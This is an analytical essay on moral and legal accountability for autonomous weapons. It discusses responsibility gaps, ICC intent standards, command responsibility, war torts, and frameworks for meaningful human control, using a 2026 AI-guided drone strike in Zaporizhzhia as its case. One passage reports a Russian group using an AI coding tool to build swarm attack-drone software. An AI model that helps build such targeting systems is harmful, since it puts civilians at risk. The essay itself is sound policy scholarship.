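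A signature settles who must answer for the weapon and gives that person a reason to be careful. It cannot make her blameworthy for something she did not control and could not foresee, just as agreeing to serve his brother's sentence doesn't make a man a thief. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that their scheme works like scapegoating without the arbitrariness, but they think informed consent makes it fair. Consent may make the penalty fair, but if the signer knew the weapon was dangerous, she was already to blame for deploying it, and if she had good reason to think it safe, her signature doesn't change what she deserves.

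### Gaps that institutions make

Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, published by a US defence institute in Hawaii in 2026, gives a blunter answer. Filler argues that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. US Navy Regulations hold a captain responsible for her ship even while she is asleep, and Filler sees no reason to treat delegation to software differently. Commanders exercise their judgment over fast weapons before launch, so he holds that an officer who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the right to delegate lethal force to it. Filler worries most that leaders will treat the machine's output as a "moral car wash" and feel that the software, rather than they themselves, approved the killing.

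This changes Sparrow's question more than it refutes his argument. Sparrow asks who deserves blame for a killing, while Filler asks who had the authority and makes that person answer for the result. The sleeping captain must answer for a collision either way, but whether she deserves blame depends on how well she had trained and organised her crew. Filler more or less agrees, since he writes that the navy removes leaders for failing to build responsible organisations and does not punish them for every failure. If the captain had done everything well, blaming her would be unfair in the way Sparrow objects to.

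Filler answers one part of Sparrow's case. He holds that nobody may use a weapon unless they can reliably understand its behaviour in the setting where they mean to use it. Under this rule, anyone who launches an aircraft that might decide to bomb prisoners has neglected a duty and is to blame for what follows. The rule closes most of the responsibility gap by keeping such aircraft out of war, which Sparrow also wants. Filler and Sparrow still disagree about a weapon that passes every reasonable test and then does something terrible.

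Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, is more open about changing the question. He imagines a drone that clears a room ahead of soldiers and kills someone in a split second, using sensor data that no human could have processed in time. Holding the commander fully responsible would be unreasonable. Smith proposes that institutions assign responsibility, with each kind of consequence treated separately. The manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, while the commander's career suffers and someone else faces criminal charges. To find a fair division, he follows the philosopher John Rawls in asking what rules people would accept if they did not know which position they would occupy. Someone who might be the lieutenant with the drone would want consequences for the executives who sold it and the officials who bought it.

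Smith, who has taught military ethics to officers and midshipmen, reports that defence consultants showed him the computer simulations they use to study tactics, and that these contained no civilians. The simulations indirectly influence what the armed forces buy. If a weapon chosen with their help later kills civilians, the institution can hardly say that it took every reasonable care.

None of this works unless institutions carry it out. In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2024) judge that the case for holding commanders responsible is robust in theory but raises significant concerns in practice, though these are not enough to rule it out.

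### Sparrow's case put to the public

Sparrow wrote that people typically balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a story based on Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, then excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. This left 307 people (103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans).

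Participants read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Depending on the version, the pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Each participant read one version, assigned at random, and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

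The table shows the difference in moral responsibility ratings between the two versions, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. The combined figures for all three countries come from Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft.

| Who was rated | Rated more responsible when | US | Japan | Germany | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot | The pilot was human | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
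| The general | The pilot was an AI system | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Average of the two | No significant difference | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but on average rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. The average was also above the midpoint in the United States and Germany separately, while the Japanese average did not differ significantly from the midpoint. Sparrow was therefore apparently wrong that people would be unwilling to hold a machine responsible. Participants held the general who sent the AI pilot more responsible than the general who sent the human pilot, but less responsible than the human pilot.

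Kneer and Christen take the results to support a prediction by the philosopher John Danaher. He expected autonomous machines to create "retribution gaps", in which people want to punish somebody although nobody deserves it, and feared that people would look for scapegoats. The ratings are consistent with that, but the questions covered only wrongness and responsibility, not punishment. Kneer and Christen also write at one point that people partly excuse those higher up the chain of command when the pilot is a machine, but their participants held the general more responsible in that version.

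The study also used only one story, in three rich countries. Participants read that the machine made its own decisions and then rated its responsibility on a scale they were given, so some of them may have gone along with the premise. Kneer and Christen call for tests with other scenarios and wordings.

Ratings like these show who or what might face public anger after a real atrocity, and they suggest that a manufacturer or a ministry could shift some of that anger onto the product. They cannot show who deserves blame. If most people blame the machine, they may be mistaken, and nearly all philosophers in this debate think they are. The general's higher rating doesn't refute Sparrow either, because he never denied that people would want to blame the commander, only that it would be fair. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, similarly argues that the desire for retribution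 cannot justify punishing anyone when a robot has done harm and there is no clear candidate for blame.

### Which weapons the argument reaches

Sparrow's argument does not rule out the weapons that armies have used for decades. Guns that shoot down missiles and munitions that hunt radars do not decide to commit atrocities. Testers can estimate how often these weapons make mistakes, and people consider those estimates when deciding where to use them. When one of them kills the wrong person, either somebody took an unreasonable risk or the death was an accident of a kind that artillery also causes. Sparrow has also changed his position. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he allowed that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics had admitted, and he looked elsewhere for what is wrong with it, in a failure to respect the people it kills.

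The full argument holds only for an unusual machine, one reliable enough that a careful commander is right to trust it, yet independent enough to commit a war crime for reasons of its own. A commander who launches an unreliable machine is reckless, and one who launches a machine with no aims of its own is responsible for it, as with artillery. A weapon run by an AI agent that makes its own plans would come closer to combining this reliability and independence than any of the hardware Sparrow listed in 2007. Commanders would also have to be slower to trust it, since good behaviour in trials may be weak evidence of what the agent will do when enemy soldiers surrender in an unfamiliar way.

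A weaker version of the argument applies to munitions that search large areas for hours using classifiers whose errors are hard to predict outside test conditions. Everyone involved in a launch may have acted reasonably, and over enough launches there will almost certainly be some deaths for which no one is to blame. But if such deaths become typical of a weapon, someone will soon be to blame for them, because a commander who has read last month's strike reports knows the risk and is responsible for taking it again. This requires strike reports, and an army that launches hundreds of drones without data links may never learn how often they kill the wrong people. Its commanders could then keep claiming ignorance, unless someone had a duty to find out.

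## Legal accountability for an unlawful strike

A commander who never learns what his drones hit may still face legal consequences, and so may his government. The five main legal routes are a claim against the state, a criminal charge against the people who planned or carried out the strike, a charge against a superior who failed to stop them, military discipline, and a civil suit for compensation. Each requires different proof. The best-documented case so far for testing these routes is a Russian drone strike on a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

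### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The drone exploded on Monday 6 July. That evening, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported the regional governor's first count of two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The final death toll was three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

On 24 August *The New York Times* reported that the drone had been choosing its final target without a human operator. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, sets out their reasons. The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a small model aeroplane, and flew in a group of about six. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. Investigators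 found that they carried the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer module that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was unencrypted, so experts could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to this particular gas station, where its software searched for propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and never reached a tank. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and scattered shrapnel.

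All the physical evidence comes from one side in the war. The *Times* photographed the modules from two other drones but did not publish pictures of the drone that killed three people, and a court would want to see its wreckage. A missing antenna proves that nobody could steer the drone at the end, but not what the software had picked out in the last seconds.

How autonomous the drone was under the Pentagon's definition is also debatable. The propane tanks at one named gas station seem to be a "specific target group" that an operator had selected. If so, the weapon was semi-autonomous, and a person had already chosen what to attack, which is the choice that matters most in law.

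### Claims against the state

A claimant against a state must show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik et al., 2026) explains why autonomy hardly affects the first point. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a 2001 codification by the UN's International Law Commission, the conduct of a state organ is an act of the state. An army is a state organ, so its strike is an act of the state whether a soldier or a machine carried out the last step. The claim is harder to prove if a militia or a private company launched the weapon. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state must have had "effective control" of such a group's operation, and that financing and equipping the group, or even selecting its targets, was not enough.

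Autonomy matters more to the second point. A claimant does not have to prove criminal intent, but many duties in IHL depend on what attackers knew or could have found out. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches the rule of distinction. The government whose munition killed the farmer on his tractor could argue that it made such a mistake and therefore broke no rule.

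Russia would find that argument difficult, because the operators apparently meant to hit a gas station. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about a place normally used by civilians, attackers must presume that it is civilian. Russia could reply that army vehicles fill up there. States already argue about larger fuel targets. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) describes Ukrainian strikes on a refinery that supplies a third of the fuel for Moscow and its region. A single retail station contributes far less to a war, and it nearly always has customers. Even if this one was a lawful target, the attackers had to weigh those customers' lives and take precautions to spare them.

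The larger problem is finding a court. Russia has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and it left the European human rights system in 2022. The Council of Europe keeps a register of damage where bereaved Ukrainians can record claims, but Russia has not agreed to pay. Nayak and colleagues found a similar problem in eleven cyber operations attributed to states. Investigators could usually identify who was behind the operations, but almost no compensation or legal consequences followed.

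### Intent and knowledge

Criminal law concerns individuals, and a prosecutor has to prove what was in the defendant's mind. The default rule at the International Criminal Court (ICC) is Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. It requires both intent and knowledge, and defines them separately for each element of a crime:

- *Conduct*: the person means to do the act, such as launching a munition.
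- *Consequence*: the person means to cause it, or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
- *Circumstance*: the person is aware that it exists, for instance that a building is a school.

The operator in the tractor case meant to launch the munition but not to kill a farmer. He knew at most that a mistake was possible, and he did not know that a tractor was in the area. The prosecution fails on consequence and circumstance, both of which concern things the munition detected after launch.

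Intent is easier to prove with a piloted drone. T4P, a coalition of Ukrainian groups that documents war crimes, points out in its *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* that the pilot may be able to watch the target almost until impact. If the video shows the drone following a woman on a bicycle round a corner, it is strong evidence of intent. A drone with no link to its operator doesn't send back such footage.

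Three war crimes in the statute are most relevant to a strike of this kind. The first is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and the second is intentionally directing one against civilian objects. Neither requires that anyone be hurt. The third is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. The statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which would be the most natural charge against someone who orders drones to destroy everything in an area.

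Lawyers have long disagreed about whether recklessness about hitting civilians is enough for a war crime. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and in the ICRC's commentary, that word includes recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

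The ICC has adopted a narrower standard. In 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, its judges suggested that a defendant could be guilty if he foresaw a crime as a possible result and accepted it. Another panel rejected this in 2009, and in 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case read "will occur" in Article 30 of the court's statute as virtual certainty. The wording supports their reading, and the states that negotiated the statute had considered a clause on recklessness and dropped it. Those who favour the broader standard point out that Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and argue that the older law on wilful attacks provides otherwise. This argument is plausible for attacks on civilians, but a prosecutor could not count on it today.

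The difference decides many cases involving autonomous weapons, because their users typically know the error rate but little about any particular error. Suppose that each launch of a munition has a 1% chance of killing a civilian. An officer who orders one launch is far from virtually certain that it will kill a civilian. If he orders 300, the chance of at least one civilian death is about 95%. He can be almost sure that the campaign will kill a civilian, even though each individual launch probably won't. Since prosecutors normally have to tie intent to a specific attack, he may escape conviction at the ICC, though he might be convicted under a recklessness standard.

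National courts can apply other standards. Many countries punish reckless or grossly negligent killing as manslaughter, and armies can try their own soldiers for it. But soldiers have immunity in an enemy's courts for lawful acts of war, so a prosecutor there still has to prove a war crime.

### When the subordinate is a machine

Command responsibility appears to avoid the problem of intent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, and they must have resulted from his failure to control his forces properly. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, much lower than the standard in Article 30.

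The rule fits a machine badly, mainly because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A munition has no intent or knowledge, so it cannot commit a crime for which its commander could share liability. The court can try only human beings, and "forces" presumably means people too. The duty to punish makes no sense for a munition that has already exploded. A commander also controls soldiers through orders, training and discipline, and they can report back or refuse. He controls a munition through its settings, and without a data link he loses even that control after launch.

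Legislators could rewrite the rule to treat a machine's strike as a crime if the same strike by a human would have been one. Oddly, an officer who carelessly launched an autonomous munition could then be convicted of a war crime as the munition's superior, while an officer who was just as careless with a howitzer could not. If negligent attacks on civilians should be crimes, it would be simpler to make them crimes whatever the weapon.

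Article 28 still applies to the people who work with the machine. If a drone crew unlawfully attacks gas stations, its commander can be liable for failing to stop the crew. But convictions are hard to get. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the limits on what he could do from another country.

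### Charges over the July strike

Ukraine is a member of the ICC, so the court can try Russians for crimes committed there even though Russia is not a member. Ukrainian courts can also try war crimes, in the defendant's absence if necessary. The table shows whom these courts might charge if the published account is right.

| Person | Possible charge | What the prosecutor must prove | Main difficulty |
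|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who programmed the flight | Attacking a civilian object | He chose the gas station knowing that it was in civilian use | Finding out who he is |
| Officer who ordered the flight | Ordering the same crime | The order covered this station, or civilian stations generally | Obtaining the order |
| Superiors | Command responsibility | They knew or should have known of such attacks and did not act | Showing knowledge and effective control |
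| Engineers who trained the software | Assisting the crime | They worked for the purpose of helping to commit it | Propane tanks also stand at military sites |

The charge of attacking a civilian object does not require anyone to have intended a death, so it does not depend on the answer to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's question, "Who intended those deaths?" Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators selected a target category and not a victim. But if they picked this gas station and knew it was an ordinary one, they committed the crime when they directed the drone there, regardless of which tank the software preferred and even though the drone missed.

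Other strikes might help to prove that people chose such places deliberately. *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported attacks on gas stations in south-eastern Ukraine five days earlier. Three days after the strike, a drone killed one person at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, according to UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026). The software is also evidence, because somebody must have decided to train it on propane tanks. A pattern of strikes makes a mistake less believable and makes it possible to hold senior officers responsible. The International Bar Association's *Strategy of darkness* describes a precedent. In June 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, who had been Russia's defence minister until the month before, and General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The charges against the two men, neither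 of whom is in custody, concerned a campaign of missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system, and the judges did not need to know who had fired each missile.

A charge over the deaths would be harder to prove. The prosecutor would have to show that the operators were attacking the customers, or that they knew the harm would be clearly excessive. Striking an open gas station makes casualties very likely, but a defence lawyer would ask what the operators knew about that station at that hour.

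### Military discipline

Armies can punish their own members without proving a war crime. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls this "administrative accountability" and thinks lawyers neglect it. It includes inquiries, non-criminal sanctions and changes to procedure. An inquiry usually has to show only that someone broke an order or fell short of a duty, so it can deal with a careless operator who is not criminally liable under Article 30. It can also find fault with a training course or a user manual rather than a person.

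After an American gunship attacked the hospital in Kunduz, military investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but unintentionally. The armed forces disciplined sixteen people and charged none with a crime. The hospital's staff thought this was far too little, but without disciplinary action no one would have been penalized.

Autonomy causes fewer problems of proof here, as long as the army has written down what each person must check. But the army judges itself, and Dickinson concedes that everything depends on officials being willing to act. An army is unlikely to discipline a crew for a strike it regards as a useful trial, and Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May.

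### Suing governments and companies

In a civil suit, the victim's family seeks money and has to meet a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor. If the family sues a government, it would normally have to show that officials owed a duty of care and breached it, and that this caused the death. Most suits against governments fail before a judge considers these questions. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that states are immune in each other's courts for what their armed forces do in war. Ukraine's Supreme Court decided in 2022 that Russia could no longer rely on its immunity in Ukrainian courts, so the families in Zaporizhzhia could probably win a judgment at home, though collecting the money would be harder.

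A family suing a manufacturer would have to show that a defect in the product or the company's negligence caused the death. This is difficult when the weapon uses a neural network, because nobody may be able to explain why it mistook a tractor for a tank. A weapon that performs within its accepted error rate also may not count as defective. American contractors have a special defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, they built the equipment to those specifications, and they warned the government of the dangers they knew about.

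An American case that predates modern AI shows how these obstacles combine. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which used the computerised Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, ruling that in combat nobody owes a duty of care to the people authorised force is directed at, even when they are targeted by mistake. Four years later the United States agreed to pay the families about $62 million, without admitting liability.

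The Zaporizhzhia strike also raises the question of whether component suppliers can be held liable. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its module, denied selling it in Russia and told the *Times* that it could not track every device through resellers. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence had found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, with markings from March 2025, years after Western countries restricted such exports. The module was not defective, so a victim's family would have to argue that Nvidia should have expected its products to reach Russian weapons and done more to prevent it. Ukrainian victims sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas on a similar theory in December 2025.

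### Whether the law leaves a gap

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that existing law is enough, because someone always decides to program and deploy an autonomous weapon, and that person is responsible for using it where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Britain has taken a similar view in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and opposed a new treaty. Burak Oktenli's article on drone swarms, *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026), agrees that the law needs no rewriting, but warns that engineers are designing systems that remove the human decision the law depends on.

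Human Rights Watch took the opposite view in a 2015 report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It argued that operators would escape liability because they lacked intent, commanders because a robot cannot commit a crime, and manufacturers because of immunities and the difficulty of proving a defect. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone flies without a communications link, investigators often cannot verify what it detected or attacked. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* treats the use of such weapons in Ukraine as evidence of a serious gap in criminal law, but their use alone does not show a gap, since it might be a crime under existing law.

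Both sides are right about different cases. When people deliberately send an autonomous weapon to a civilian place, as they apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, existing crimes cover the attack. The obstacles are finding and arresting the suspects, as they would be if a pilot had flown the drone. When everybody has taken proper care, as in the last version of the tractor case, nobody is criminally liable, and nobody should be. The gap lies between these cases, where a commander accepts a serious risk to civilians without being virtually certain of harm. It existed before autonomous weapons, because a reckless artillery officer benefits from the same reading of Article 30, but autonomous weapons will put many more decisions in it. Schmitt's reply does not remove the gap, because a commander can be responsible for a deployment in every ordinary sense and still lack the state of mind that the ICC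 requires.

### Paying without proof of fault

In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. She argued that a state should pay for serious violations of IHL by its autonomous weapons even if no individual had the intent needed for a war crime, much as tort law makes companies pay for accidents with dangerous machinery. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks with any weapon.

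The later version would help the farmer's family most, because they would have to prove only that the army's munition killed him. It would also give the defence ministry a financial reason to buy munitions that make fewer mistakes. But a rich state might treat the payments as a licence fee, so war torts should supplement criminal law, not replace it. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that cause the most harm have the least reason to agree.

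Nayak and colleagues have drafted similar treaty language for cyber weapons. A state would be responsible for what an autonomous system does within the limits of its authorisation, whether or not a human took part in the targeting decision. The state could escape responsibility by showing both that it had scored highly enough on a measure of human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. That exception seems a mistake, because victims most need protection from a weapon that goes beyond its programming, and they had even less say in the programming than the state did.

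Making companies liable would extend accountability to people who know the software better than any officer does. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the draft text in the UN talks gives companies no responsibility. The case for liability is good when a firm trains targeting software and hides its weaknesses, but weaker for makers of general-purpose products. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a separate case, in which a Russian group used the AI company's coding tool to write and test software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones. Anthropic says it disrupted the group's activities. A duty to look for such misuse and stop it is reasonable, but liability for every weapon that someone builds with a common tool would come close to penalizing companies for selling general-purpose products.

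### Records and weapons reviews

Most of these routes fail for lack of evidence, and better records would help with nearly all of them. Oktenli wants a log that nobody can alter. It would show whether the weapon's sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its target identification, when each step happened and whether the assessment fluctuated. Investigators could then test the attack against the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. But Oktenli acknowledges that if an enemy has been feeding the sensors false information for weeks, the log will still look orderly.

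A cheap drone without a link also destroys its log when it explodes. In Zaporizhzhia some drones failed to detonate, and the Russians had not encrypted their memory, but investigators cannot count on this. A more reliable method would be to record at the launch site who programmed the flight, what target they entered, what they knew about civilians there and who approved it. Intent and knowledge also depend on these facts. Armies could keep such records now at little cost. An army that attacks gas stations on purpose will not give its records to a prosecutor, so requiring them would help most in armies that already investigate themselves.

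Weapons reviews, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, can create evidence even earlier. If a review records that a classifier confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, every commander who receives it knows of the risk, and a later strike on farmland looks reckless rather than accidental. Oktenli proposes that reviewers should also have to say, before a swarm flies, when a human makes a judgment in each mode of operation. This is easy if each drone attacks only after its own confirmation, and harder if the swarm follows one lead drone or counts as successful when enough of its members get through.

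States review their own weapons and do not have to publish the reviews. Nayak and colleagues propose adding an independent AI expert and a specialist in IHL to the panel that reviews cyber weapons, and sending the panel's findings to the ICRC within 90 days of the system being ready for use. Outside reviewers would make it harder to approve a weapon on thin evidence, though governments will resist disclosing how their weapons fail. A review would also have to start again whenever engineers retrain the software. The drone used in Zaporizhzhia might have passed even a strict review, because a weapon that finds propane tanks can lawfully be used against a military fuel depot.

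## Meaningful human control

A weapons review approves a type of weapon, but it cannot determine whether the people who use it will have enough control over a particular attack. Such control is usually called "meaningful human control". Many governments say they want it, but they have not agreed on what it requires.

### What the phrase was meant to rule out

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered diplomacy through Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. The group called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. A year later, its paper *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) made the ban part of a broader demand that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. A state would then have to show that people controlled the attack, and could not avoid this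 requirement by arguing that its machine was merely "automated".

In November 2013 the group took the idea to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. Article 36's memo for the delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. The group wanted to exclude arrangements like this, in which a person is in the loop but has no meaningful control. In *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2014), Article 36 argued that existing law already implies human control over when, where and how armies use weapons, and asked states to make the requirement explicit.

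The phrase caught on quickly. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at a CCW meeting, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), which campaigned for a ban, used the phrase in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) to define the weapons they opposed. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, partly attribute this success to "constructive ambiguity". Diplomats could understand the phrase without technical knowledge and avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. But not everyone who adopted it tied it to individual attacks, so it became unclear whether people had to control each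 attack, the weapon or the whole operation.

### Four accounts of control

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, offered CCW delegates a fuller account. Heather Roff is a political scientist, and Richard Moyes runs Article 36. They treat control as a matter of degree and list what increases it:

- *Technology* that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and that fails gracefully when it breaks.
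- *Information* that gives the user an accurate picture of the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- *Timely action* by a person who starts the weapon while the information is still relevant, with some means of intervening later.
- *Accountability*, so that people know they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

Roff and Moyes set few limits on intervention. Another machine may carry it out, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. They are stricter about who must have control. Because the law obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, they require human control of each attack at the tactical level. A general's control over the whole campaign does not satisfy this requirement, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a human order. Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not say how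 large or long an "attack" can be. An army could call a week of strikes across a province a single attack, and they want the requirement of human control to prevent such a broad definition.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia, for example, does not respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person's decisions are not his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, apply this theory to people and machines acting together and conclude that control requires two conditions to be met.

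*Tracking* means that the whole system, including its human members, responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts behind them. If there are children at the target, the system must detect them, and it must not report children who aren't there. If their presence is a reason to call off the attack, the system's behaviour must change accordingly. A good record does not prove that a system tracks these reasons and facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was responding to the snow in the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a munition that has hit only tanks on a test range might be responding to a feature that tractors also have.

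*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

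An attack can be under human control in this sense and still be wrong. A commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, meets both conditions for control and is guilty of the result. The Russians who sent a drone to the gas station in Zaporizhzhia may have had this kind of control.

In their 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher Tamburrini give human control three functions. As a *fail-safe*, it should prevent a malfunction from resulting in an attack on civilians or excessive harm. It should secure *accountability* by ensuring that somebody meets the legal conditions for responsibility if an attack by the weapon is unlawful. And it should preserve *moral agency*, so that a human, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.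 This last function protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

They then distinguish five levels of control:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, but a human can veto it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

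Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules that depend on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Approval might be enough for a target that planners have already located. It might also be enough on the high seas or in a desert if a human confirms that no civilians are there. A veto might be enough for guns that defend a base against incoming rockets. Level 5 is never enough, and a weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm is always a reason for stricter control.

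Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice, and looks instead at how armed forces already operate. She finds that control is spread across the targeting process, from the commander's objective to the damage assessment. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building it hits, and relies on colleagues who identified and checked it beforehand. Ordinary air strikes would therefore fail a requirement that a single person understand and control the whole attack. The Dutch government has taken a similar position, and the legal scholar Mark Roorda has argued that NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack.

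### The tractor case with two searches

The munition in the tractor case, with its error rate of one civilian vehicle in a thousand, can be sent on a short or a long search. On a *short search*, it covers 1 square kilometre of farmland for ten minutes, while a scout drone watches the ground and the operator can call the munition off by radio. On a *long search*, it covers 100 square kilometres for a day, without a radio link.

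On the short search, the munition will probably meet no civilian vehicles, and if it meets one, the chance of a mistaken attack is 0.1%. Over a day, it might examine 200 of them. If its errors are independent and it finds no real target first, the chance that it attacks one by mistake is about 18%. The day also includes a sunrise and a sunset, when low sun may confuse the classifier. The software is the same in both cases, but the user can predict much less about the day-long search. Roff and Moyes write more generally that a wider area, a longer time and a more complex environment reduce a commander's ability to foresee outcomes.

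| Requirement | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate information (Roff and Moyes) | Met while the scout drone is watching | Fails once people have had time to move |
| Means of intervening (Roff and Moyes) | Met until the dive is too late to stop | Fails at launch, unless an automatic cut-off counts |
| Tracking (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Met by munition and crew together | Fails when civilians can enter unnoticed |
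| Tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Depends on what the crew learned beforehand | Depends on what the commander learned beforehand |
| Fail-safe (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | Met, if the veto is quick enough | Fails |
| Accountability (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | Met | Doubtful, because the user can plead ignorance |
| Moral agency (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | Fails unless the operator approves the target | Fails |
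| Control across the targeting process (Ekelhof) | Met, if planners did their work | Met on paper, but the last check may be a day old |

On the short search, the crew can see the farmer turn in at the gate and call the munition off, so the munition and crew together respond to the reason for sparing him, even though the munition itself recognises tractors no better than on the long search. At 20 kilometres an hour, a tractor covers more than three kilometres in ten minutes, so the crew has to watch the surrounding lanes too. On the long search, only the classifier can respond to the farmer, and it misidentifies him as a target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that engineers can also improve tracking by changing the environment, for instance by giving self-driving cars a separate lane. An army could confine long searches to places that civilians cannot reach, but civilians can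 usually reach farmland.

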